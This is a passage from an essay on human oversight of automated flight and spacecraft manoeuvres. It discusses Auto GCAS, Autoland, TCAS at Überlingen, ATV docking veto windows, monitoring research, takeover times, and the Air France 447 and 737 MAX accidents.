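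A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery, because the pilot needs time to react to it. It would have to sound at about 870 m to give the pilot two seconds. In this example, that is more than a second before the pilot had intended to pull up, so the warning would sound on every run and the pilot would soon learn to ignore it.

Inagaki and Sheridan make the same comparison for cars, using probabilities. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to respond, and the driver then reacts in time. Automatic braking needs only the two detections. If each detection is correct 98% of the time and drivers react in time to 80% of warnings, automatic braking prevents 96% of accidents and warnings prevent 77%. An unconscious pilot cannot react, so a warning would not prevent an accident.

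A computer makes fewer mistakes about whether a situation is dangerous if it waits to collect more information. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the person has less time to respond. It affects automatic action much less, as long as the machine still starts early enough to complete the manoeuvre. However, a false automatic intervention is more serious than a false warning. For example, sudden braking on a clear road could cause a rear-end collision.

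Drivers in simulator experiments accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a computer that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. One solution is to stiffen the steering wheel but let the driver overcome the resistance. On this view, pilots should accept Auto GCAS relatively easily, because it usually does what they would want to do and they can override it if they disagree.

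By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved more than ten F-16 pilots, according to official counts. In one well-known case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw this and radioed him to recover, but had no way to fly the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness.

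Such counts are more convincing because the system triggers late. In the example above, it acts with only 50 m to spare, which the aircraft would cover in less than 0.3 s. Few pilots who had not yet reacted could have saved themselves in that time. If the system acted several seconds earlier, many of the pilots it appeared to rescue would have been about to pull up anyway.

Auto GCAS cannot prevent every crash. Its stored terrain map doesn't show other aircraft. If the navigation system has the wrong position, the computer compares the predicted path with the wrong piece of ground. A slow or damaged aircraft may be unable to pull 5 g. In these cases, the pilot cannot rely on the system to act, or to act correctly.

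### Garmin Autoland: two pilots who let it continue

A passenger can start Garmin's Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically if it detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then takes over the rest of the flight: it chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands the aircraft and stops on the runway. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

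Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but the loss of pressure triggered Autoland. The system broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely.

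The pilots could have cancelled Autoland but decided to leave it engaged. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The operator also said they could not keep only some of the emergency system's functions.

Autoland took over on a false alarm that the pilots were incapacitated, although the emergency itself was real. The mistake did little harm because the pilots could still watch the automation and cancel it. Taking over early was reasonable, since an unprotected crew might soon have been unable to press a button.

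The machine started the transfer of control, and the pilots approved it by not intervening. They were silent on the radio, so a listener could not have known whether they were conscious. Controllers had to plan for an aircraft that nobody on board could fly, although two qualified pilots were supervising it.

A more accurate message could have announced an automatic emergency landing and said that the pilots' condition was unknown. Better still, the crew could have had a simple way to confirm that they were conscious without cancelling the landing. Controllers would then have known that they could ask the crew for a different runway or a delay. The system can use one signal to decide who flies the aircraft and another to report who is able to fly it.

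### TCAS and Überlingen: conflicting orders

When two aircraft are about to collide, more than one person has authority. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in airliners, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, the advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong, since TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary advisories.

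On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) advised them to climb. They followed the controller and kept descending. The 757's crew also descended, as their own TCAS advised. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

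The Tupolev's crew had final authority over their aircraft, as Billings's principle requires, but they had only seconds to choose between two contradictory instructions. The controller could not see which advisories the two TCAS units had given, so he did not know that he had sent the Tupolev the same way as the 757.

A simplified calculation shows why ignoring a coordinated advisory is dangerous. Suppose two aircraft at the same height receive advisories 25 seconds before they would meet, and both crews respond after five seconds. If one climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 ft per minute, they are about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they pass. If the crew told to climb stays level instead, the separation is only about 500 ft. If that crew descends at the same rate as the other aircraft, the separation is zero.

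Each crew's safety therefore depends partly on what the other crew does. Overriding Auto GCAS mainly risks the pilot's own aircraft, but doing the opposite of a TCAS advisory also defeats the other crew's escape. This is a strong reason to limit individual discretion. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, clarified in its procedures that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots still had to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

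Airbus later connected TCAS to the autopilot, starting with its A380 airliner in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the climb or descent that the pilots would otherwise fly by hand. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

The automatic version also avoids the other aircraft when the pilots freeze or hesitate, whereas ordinary TCAS would leave them on a collision course. A crew can still obey a controller by mistake, but they first have to take control from the autopilot. The autopilot can also respond sooner than a surprised pilot. In the example above, if both aircraft responded after one second instead of five, they would pass about 1,200 ft apart instead of 1,000 ft.

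The autopilot also flies unnecessary advisories unless somebody stops it. An unneeded climb usually does much less harm than a collision, so this is a reasonable trade-off as long as such advisories remain rare. The automatic version works only while the autopilot is on. A pilot flying by hand still has to carry out the manoeuvre, and if that pilot passes out, another crew member has to take over within seconds.

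## What a person can oversee in a manoeuvre they cannot fly

People can often judge work that they could not do themselves. A passenger who has never piloted a plane can see whether an airliner is in line with the runway. Alexander Gerst could use a ruler to tell whether the last ATV was coming in too fast, although he could not steer it. A designer who wants a person to oversee a machine has to know the limits of this ability.

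In *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, the engineer Steven Landry (2021) argues that people cannot monitor automation if they are completely unable to perform its task. His example is the stability computer in many modern fighters. Pilots could not fly these aircraft without it, so nobody expects them to supervise it, and they have to eject if it fails.

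Landry is right about the fighter, but Gerst is a counterexample to the general rule. The more important factors are where an error first becomes visible and how long it then takes to do harm.

### Where an error becomes visible

Some results are easy to check but hard to produce. ATV's computers had to fire the right combination of thrusters repeatedly to keep the ship on course. The crew only had to check that the target on the ship's nose stayed in the right place on their screen. A bad thruster command would make the target drift, and at a few centimetres per second the crew had time to notice.

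In other cases, people can check the plan before the machine carries it out. Lane (2015), in *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, describes a position at NASA's control centre in Houston responsible for independently calculating the engine burns for some of the ships approaching the space station. If the result differs from the planned burn, controllers can look for the reason before the engines fire. This check protects against errors in the plan, but not against a thruster that sticks during the manoeuvre.

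The pilot can make neither check on the fighter's stability computer. Its errors appear first in the control inputs, which change too fast for a person to follow, and by the time the pilot feels the result, the aircraft may be out of control. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues) raises the same problem for electric aircraft with eight rotors, where it is unclear what a pilot could do if the system that controls the rotors had a catastrophic fault. Engineers have to test such a system thoroughly and give it backups, because nobody can supervise it in flight.

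Too much work can also make oversight impossible. Landry discusses proposed automation that would let air traffic control handle two to three times as many aircraft. In simulations, controllers' ability to find and resolve conflicts dropped sharply above about 1.5 times the current traffic, or about twice the current traffic if they had substantial help from automation. A controller can easily judge whether two planned paths are far enough apart, but can't check so many pairs. Landry concludes that the automation must either never fail or fail gradually enough for the controllers to take over.

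### Setting limits in advance

A person can do some of the overseeing before the manoeuvre starts, by setting its goal and limits. Only this form of oversight still works if the person later passes out.

The International Space Station has several such limits. When Europe and Japan proposed cargo ships for it in the mid-1990s, the approach rules included an imaginary boundary called the approach ellipsoid. The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* describes it as 4 by 2 km, with a keep-out sphere 200 m wide inside it. The 200 m is probably the sphere's radius, because the station is about 109 m long and a sphere 200 m across would leave less than 50 m of clear space at each end. ATV's hold point at 249 m would also have been oddly far outside a sphere that small.

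A keep-out zone is a region that a ship must not enter unintentionally. *JERG-2-026*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's standard for satellites that service other spacecraft, requires the zone to enclose the whole target and to allow for uncertainty about its orbit and attitude. The zone can have any shape. A ship that is going to dock must enter it, along an approach corridor. ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006) describes ATV's corridor as a funnel that narrowed towards the port, with a set closing speed.

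Lane explains that the corridors mark the space engineers have analysed and found safe. They analyse only the space the ship needs, so nobody has checked what might happen outside it. This makes the observer's job much easier, because an astronaut only has to see that the ship has left the corridor. Predicting whether a straying ship will hit the station would require calculating its orbit.

The rules also called for trajectories on which a ship that lost all its thrusters would drift for at least 24 hours without hitting the station. This gives people time to work out what to do.

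The size of these zones is a compromise. A large ellipsoid gives more margin but takes up more space, and the ship may reach its edge before it has a reliable radio link with the station. With a small one, even a slight change in the analysis could create a safety problem. Tight limits also cause false alarms. Before the first ATV docking, Bob Chesson, ESA's head of human spaceflight operations, said that ground tests had often triggered escape manoeuvres when nothing was wrong (Clark, 2008, *Jules Verne gets clearance for approach and docking*). An escape within the last 3.5 km would have delayed docking until the next opportunity, two days later. That delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, but a pilot running out of oxygen could not wait that long.

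### Approving each stage

ATV spent a lot of time at its hold points, waiting for people to approve the next stage. ESA's *ATV-1 Jules Verne operations* (2008) gives a timetable for the first docking in which the ship stood still for 90 of the 156 minutes between its arrival at 3.5 km and its capture.

These stops let controllers confirm that each new sensor worked before the ship depended on it. At 3.5 km, the station's crew began to receive data from the Kurs radar, which supplemented the ship's satellite navigation. At 249 m, the ship switched on the laser instruments that would guide it to the port.

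Crews can also use a stop to check their own controls. On early flights of SpaceX's Dragon cargo ship, astronauts tested their hold and abort commands while it was stopped 250 m below the station, according to Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile*. Dragon stopped again at 30 m and then at 10 m, where the station's robotic arm caught it.

The person's approval means little unless they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own sensors, or enough time to ask somebody who has it.

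It must also be clear whose approval counts. ATV's controllers in Toulouse needed authorisation from Moscow, because the ship docked at the Russian part of the station. Lane notes that the command structure has to be unified at some point during an approach. It is best to settle who is in charge while the ship is far away, since a disagreement at 11 m would use up time the crew might need.

### Watching the corridor

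A funnel-shaped corridor is easy to monitor by camera. If it widens by 4° on each side of the centre line, its edge is about 17 m from the centre line at 250 m and 1.4 m from it at 20 m. A camera close to the port, looking straight out along the corridor, shows the edge 4° from the centre of the picture at both distances. An astronaut can therefore use one fixed circle on the screen for the whole approach, without knowing the distance.

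The circle shows only sideways errors. A ship that approaches along the centreline at three times the planned speed stays inside it until it reaches the port. To catch this, the observer needs range data or repeated measurements of the ship's apparent size, like Gerst's. Observers should know which errors their check misses, or they may take a well-centred picture as proof that everything is fine.

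When something goes wrong, the person can stop the ship or send it back. Before the practice ESCAPE on the second demonstration day, ATV's crew tried a RETREAT, which took the ship from 11 m back to 19 m.

The machine can often make this decision itself. ATV had a separate monitoring unit that could cut off the main control system and start an avoidance manoeuvre using its own hardware, according to ESA's *ATV Jules Verne docked to the ISS*. This was an early system similar to run time assurance. In February 2017, a Dragon's computers broke off its approach because they found an incorrect value in the data on its position relative to the station. NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017) reports that the ship was in excellent condition and that controllers planned another attempt the next day. An astronaut watching the ship would probably have seen nothing unusual.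 On ATV, ESA counted the crew as an extra layer of safety beyond four others, which included the ship's monitoring systems and ground controllers.

People can also review a manoeuvre afterwards and decide whether the machine may go on to something riskier. ATV's first demonstration day ended with an escape from 3.5 km. Controllers analysed the results before they allowed the second day, when the ship came within 11 m. Managers from the station's partner agencies then met to approve the docking. For a manoeuvre that is over in seconds, a review and the limits set beforehand may be the only oversight people can provide.

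### Testing whether a veto is real

An abort button is useful only if the person has time to press it. The time budget gives a simple test of whether a veto window is long enough:

time to contact − time to complete an abort > time to notice + time to judge + time to act

Suppose a ship is 10 m from the port and closing at 0.1 m/s, so it will make contact in 100 seconds. If its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 m/s every second, it needs ten seconds to stop, which leaves the person 90 seconds to intervene. If they take 20 seconds to notice a problem, ten to judge it and five to send the command, they need 35 seconds, so they have time to veto the docking.

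| Situation | Time to contact or completion | Time to complete an abort | Left for the person | Needed by the person | Is the veto real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m away at 0.1 m/s | 100 s | 10 s | 90 s | 35 s | Yes |
| 3 m away at 0.1 m/s | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s | 35 s | No |
| Manoeuvre lasting two seconds | 2 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 5 s | No |

The first two rows assume that the ship keeps to its planned speed, but a fault may change that speed. Suppose a thruster sticks open when the ship is 10 m away and pushes it towards the station at 0.01 m/s². The ship would then make contact after 36 seconds instead of 100. If the abort shuts off the stuck thruster and brakes as before, the person has to send it within about 22 seconds. Someone who needs 35 seconds would be too late, even though they would have had ample time at the planned speed. Designers therefore have to apply the test to each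 fault they expect the person to catch, starting from the moment the fault becomes visible.

The crew may also lose the ability to abort before contact. The crew overseeing ATV could not send an abort once the ship was within 3 ft (0.9 m) of its docking target, which was called the Crew Hands-Off Point. Chesson told Clark that thruster exhaust could damage the station at such close range, so an emergency manoeuvre might do more harm than good. The limit also allowed for the crew's reaction time. At the planned 7.5 cm/s, the ship would reach this point about 12 seconds before contact, so the crew had about two and a quarter minutes to abort after the ship left its hold point at 11 m. For later Dragon ships that dock by themselves, the hands-off point is about 2 m out.

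A two-second thruster burst gives a person too little time to intervene. If cancelling it takes half a second, they have 1.5 seconds to notice, judge and act, whereas TCAS allows trained pilots five seconds just to begin a climb. In practice, the system works at level 7 or above on the scale of automation, though its designers may describe it as level 6, where a person can veto an action before it happens. The person's real choice comes earlier, when they decide whether to arm the system.

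### How well people monitor

The test assumes that the person is paying attention, which is hard to do when the machine nearly always works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how automation affects people's monitoring. Participants flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. The researchers called the poorer monitoring complacency.

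When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. In a later experiment with 12 people who again had several tasks, moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not help. A designer should therefore try to free the overseer from other work, which is easier in a planned docking than in an emergency. ATV's crew, for example, could concentrate on the ship during the last half hour before docking. But even the most reliable system in these experiments failed about one time in eight, far more often than a real docking system, so an astronaut who has never seen a failure may be slower than the participants to believe that one is happening.

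Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. When the pilot cannot fly the manoeuvre, the machine has to select actions, so designers cannot avoid the problem by automating less and have to find other ways to keep the pilot informed.

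Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to rely on exact figures from a laboratory, but the experiments' general warning still seems sound for a task as simple as watching a ship approach.

Giving the person an active part may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the final weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled the release. An overseer who gives the "GO" at a hold point has a similar part.

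The effect may also depend on experience. In *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested 15 novices and 12 experts (astronauts, reserve astronauts and trainers) in a Chinese docking simulator. Each run began 120 m from the target and lasted about seven minutes. Participants controlled everything in some runs, and in others they controlled only straight-line movement while the computer handled rotation. With the computer's help, novices docked more accurately, felt less burdened and reported understanding the situation better. The experts docked no more accurately, and their awareness of the situation may have suffered. But they had at least 300 hours of manual training and had never used the computer-aided mode, so they might have done better with practice in it.

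More recent work with AI suggests that people can defer to a machine even when they have time to check it. In a 2023 study of breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about 20% correctly, and the most experienced, of whom there were only a handful, about 46%. Skill clearly helped, but it was not enough on its own to protect radiologists who could do the task themselves. Research on partly automated cars is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often with the automation on, while others did not.

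A computer simulation described by Neogi and colleagues modelled a whole team during a day of 60 delivery flights by five electric aircraft, one of which had a failing battery. No form of monitoring caught every case without false alarms. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked it, so even a perfectly diligent monitor can fail if the information arrives at the wrong time. Busy team members also put off their checks until it was too late. The simulation had no human participants, so it leaves out boredom and misplaced trust.

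### What the person should control

Landry proposes a different role for people. He divides the work of keeping any system safe into four functions: detecting that the system is heading for failure, correcting the problem, detecting whether an outside event could cause a failure faster than anyone could respond, and removing that possibility. He calls the speed at which a safe situation could turn into a failure its "intensity", and argues that people should control it.

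Landry's example is a car following a truck at 55 mph. The car is in no danger as long as the truck keeps going, but if the car is too close and the truck brakes hard, the driver cannot avoid a crash. Landry assumes that both vehicles can brake equally hard and that the driver reacts within one second. He gives the smallest safe gap as 32.5 ft, which appears to be a mistake. Since both vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in that second, about 81 ft.

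A machine could keep that gap, but Landry thinks the results would be poor. If every car kept it, the road would carry less traffic, and other drivers would keep cutting in. People routinely estimate how likely the truck is to brake, and they accept some risk, which he thinks a machine could not easily do. He says automatic methods of controlling intensity would probably reduce airspace capacity too.

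This shows that some automatic methods are too cautious, but not that a machine can never weigh such risks. Many cars already have cruise control that keeps a following distance chosen by the driver. The driver decides how much risk to accept and the machine adjusts the speed, which preserves the most important part of Landry's argument.

The same division works well in docking, where the closing rate largely determines the intensity. ATV slowed from about 40 cm/s to 7 cm/s during its final approach. From 11 m, it would have reached the port in under half a minute at the higher speed, but took more than two and a half minutes at the lower one. Choosing a low speed in advance therefore gives people more time to intervene. A pilot diving towards the ground cannot make that choice once the emergency has begun, but could have set a higher minimum altitude beforehand.

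Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, objects to making people passive overseers at all. In a talk reported by Aerospace America, she said that current designs let automation act freely and rely on a person to spot subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. She cited the 1951 report that contains the Fitts list for the claim that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues point out that the claim in the report is about *passive* monitors. This distinction supports Pritchett's case because it suggests that people could monitor better if the task were better designed.

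Pritchett wants automation to behave more like a good colleague. It should announce what it is doing and why, explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can follow, and ask for help when it nears its limits. She would give routine radio calls and system checks to the machine and let pilots do more of the flying. She points out that something technical goes wrong on about 20% of normal airline flights, and the pilots usually deal with it quietly. Neogi and colleagues cite similar evidence from major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction.

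More flying does not help a pilot who cannot fly the manoeuvre, but better announcements from the machine do. If the machine announces that it will back away when the closing rate exceeds 0.12 m/s, the pilot can judge that plan in advance and notice if the machine doesn't follow it. Requests for help are harder to automate, because software that has mistaken the orientation of a plain cylinder may assign complete confidence to its estimate, and then nothing would trigger a request.

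### Responsibility without control

An overseer who had no real chance to intervene may still be blamed for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

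The collision of Progress M-34 with Mir partly fits this description. Energia put Vasily Tsibliev's errors first among the causes, although the test it oversaw had left him without range or closing-rate readings. But he was flying the Progress himself, so he had more control than someone who only oversees.

One reply to Elish is that operators sometimes have a real chance to prevent an accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She had a usable veto, so some blame seems fair, but Uber had given her the kind of passive monitoring that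 people do badly.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer another reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), arguing that people can control a system without operating it. For this, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. That person may be a designer. On this view, responsibility for a two-second manoeuvre lies mainly with those who designed, approved and armed the machine.

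Pritchett notes that under American rules the pilot in command, even a remote one, is responsible for the flight however much of it is automated. Neogi and colleagues add that separating authority from responsibility creates extra work, because whoever is responsible has to monitor whoever is acting. The veto test is a fairer way to judge an individual. If an alert and competent person would not have had time to intervene, the failure to do so is not a basis for judging the individual's conduct.

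### EASA's levels of AI

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how much authority they leave to the person. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out six levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Makes decisions and acts under the person's direction | Full |
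| 2B | Makes decisions and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts, and alerts the person if they need to step in | Limited |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts without supervision | None |

ATV falls outside this scheme because engineers wrote its rules by hand. If a learned controller flew the same approach with the same crew watching, it would probably belong at level 2B, because the crew could follow its progress and would have a couple of minutes to stop it.

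A learned controller that performed a two-second emergency manoeuvre would be harder to classify. Level 3 would be more accurate, because nobody can supervise an action that is over before they can react, though its designers might point to the pilot's override button and call it level 2B. The choice also affects whether the designers have detailed EASA guidance to follow, because the concept paper provides it only for levels 1 and 2.

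## When the machine fails: handback, manual backup or a safe state

Any machine that flies a manoeuvre can break down, lose a sensor or act on false data. Designers can plan for the machine to return control to the pilot (a handback), for a second, independent machine to take over, or for the vehicle to enter a safe state, where nothing gets much worse while people work out what to do.

| Fallback | It works if | It fails if |
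|---|---|---|
| Handback to the pilot | The pilot can fly the vehicle with whatever still works, has practised recently and has time to understand the problem | The pilot is surprised, out of practice or physically unable to fly |
| Second independent machine | It does not share the fault, and something switches to it in time | Both machines have the same software error, power supply or faulty sensor |
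| Safe state | The vehicle can still reach that state and stay there until help comes | No such state exists, or the fuel or oxygen runs out first |

If designers automated a manoeuvre because nobody can fly it, the safety plan cannot be to hand control back to the pilot. A pilot who was too slow to fly it before the machine failed will still be too slow afterwards, and the failure has probably made the manoeuvre harder.

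### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why handback is difficult even for people who once did the job well. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Without practice, people get worse at judging when and how strongly to correct, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may overshoot like a beginner. In a vehicle, such overcorrection can start a pilot-induced oscillation.

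The person also has to know what is going on. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time for this and must act on very little information.

A machine usually hands over when something has gone wrong, so the person may have to do things they don't normally do. Bainbridge argues that they then need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation tends to leave them less skilled, and the failure makes them busier.

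Automation can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. If a leaking thruster pushes a spacecraft sideways, the control system may fire other thrusters to cancel the push, and the spacecraft will seem to be on course until those thrusters can no longer keep up. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for such unusual activity and fail in an obvious way. On a spacecraft, one sign would be unexpectedly high propellant use, as it was on Gemini 8.

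Her main remedy is practice, either controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or training in a simulator. People need a realistic simulator to learn quick, accurate reactions, but a simple one can teach them the basic behaviour of the system. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, people also need to practise general strategies for solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job.

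Bainbridge also matched the fallback to the speed of the failure. People can deal with a failure by hand if they can safely leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If they have less time, thoroughly rehearsed responses may gain them a little more, and a machine can carry out any actions they don't have time for. A failure that takes only a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the system.

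*Ironies of Automation* is an argument, not an experiment, and gives no figures for how quickly skills fade or how long a takeover lasts. Research on automated cars has since produced many measurements of takeover time.

### Takeover times in cars

In some automated cars, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the computer reaches its limits. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or the hazard's appearance, to the driver's first steering or braking input.

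Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 s, but averages in different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Several things made a difference within studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
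|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Being able to anticipate the takeover | −0.54 s |
| An audible alarm instead of only a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and audible alarms come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the figure for holding a device. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the alarm. Designers could therefore save time by putting the manual controls where the overseer already sits.

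Average takeover times are a poor basis for a safety limit. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some people may take much longer than average and that collisions are found among these outliers. In one dense-traffic experiment listed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), young drivers took an average of 3.52 s to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 s. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, one driver in 100 would need more than 7 s and one in 1,000 more than 9 s.

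In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improved when drivers had somewhat more time than they needed, but got worse when they had far too much. Drivers may assume a very early request is a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin.

These results apply only loosely to trained crews. Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and in 92 of the 129 the same people took part in several conditions, so the takeovers were often not a complete surprise. Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of only 1.14 s from four car manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers. If those drivers were professional testers waiting for the car to make a mistake, they were more like pilots on alert than ordinary motorists.

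Training should make pilots quicker to act, but an aircraft fault is often harder to understand than an obstacle on the road, and a pilot cannot pull over. The studies also measure only the time to the first input, whether or not it was the right one, and a pilot who takes the controls within a second can still lose the aircraft.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 ft when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, in turbulence. One of them almost immediately announced that he had the controls, a takeover time that would have been excellent in a driving study.

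The loss of the speed readings had put the flight control computers into a backup mode that made the aircraft more sensitive in roll and removed its automatic protection against stalling. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.) The pilot overcorrected, and the aircraft rocked from side to side for about half a minute. He also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

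The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not practised flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, so it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

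The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the pilots had to take over from the autopilot with no time to prepare, and they had rarely practised the task. But other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the handback was survivable. A designer who looked only at what most crews did would have judged it safe.

The pilots could also have put the aircraft in a safe state by holding a normal cruising attitude and engine power, which would have kept it close to a safe speed even without speed readings. A machine could probably have done the same for a minute or two while the crew worked out what had happened, since the instruments that measure attitude were still working.

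### The 737 MAX accidents

The Air France autopilot switched off when its data became unreliable. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system kept acting on a false reading, and the pilots had to work out what it was doing and stop it.

The system, called MCAS, was meant to push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It moved the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the angle reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. The original version relied on a single angle sensor on each flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

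On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air aircraft read about 20° too high. Warnings about stalling, speed and altitude came on soon after takeoff. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and reached their destination. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, so at least one person could think about the problem without having to fly.

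Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. In one of its own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. American accident investigators later concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the many other alarms that a faulty sensor could set off. The designers had in effect made the pilots the fallback without checking that they would have enough time to react.

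On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault. By then pilots had instructions for dealing with it, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had identified the right procedure but could no longer complete it. A designer therefore has to test a manual fallback at the speeds and loads that the failure may produce.

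Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Switching off is acceptable here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### Making a second machine independent

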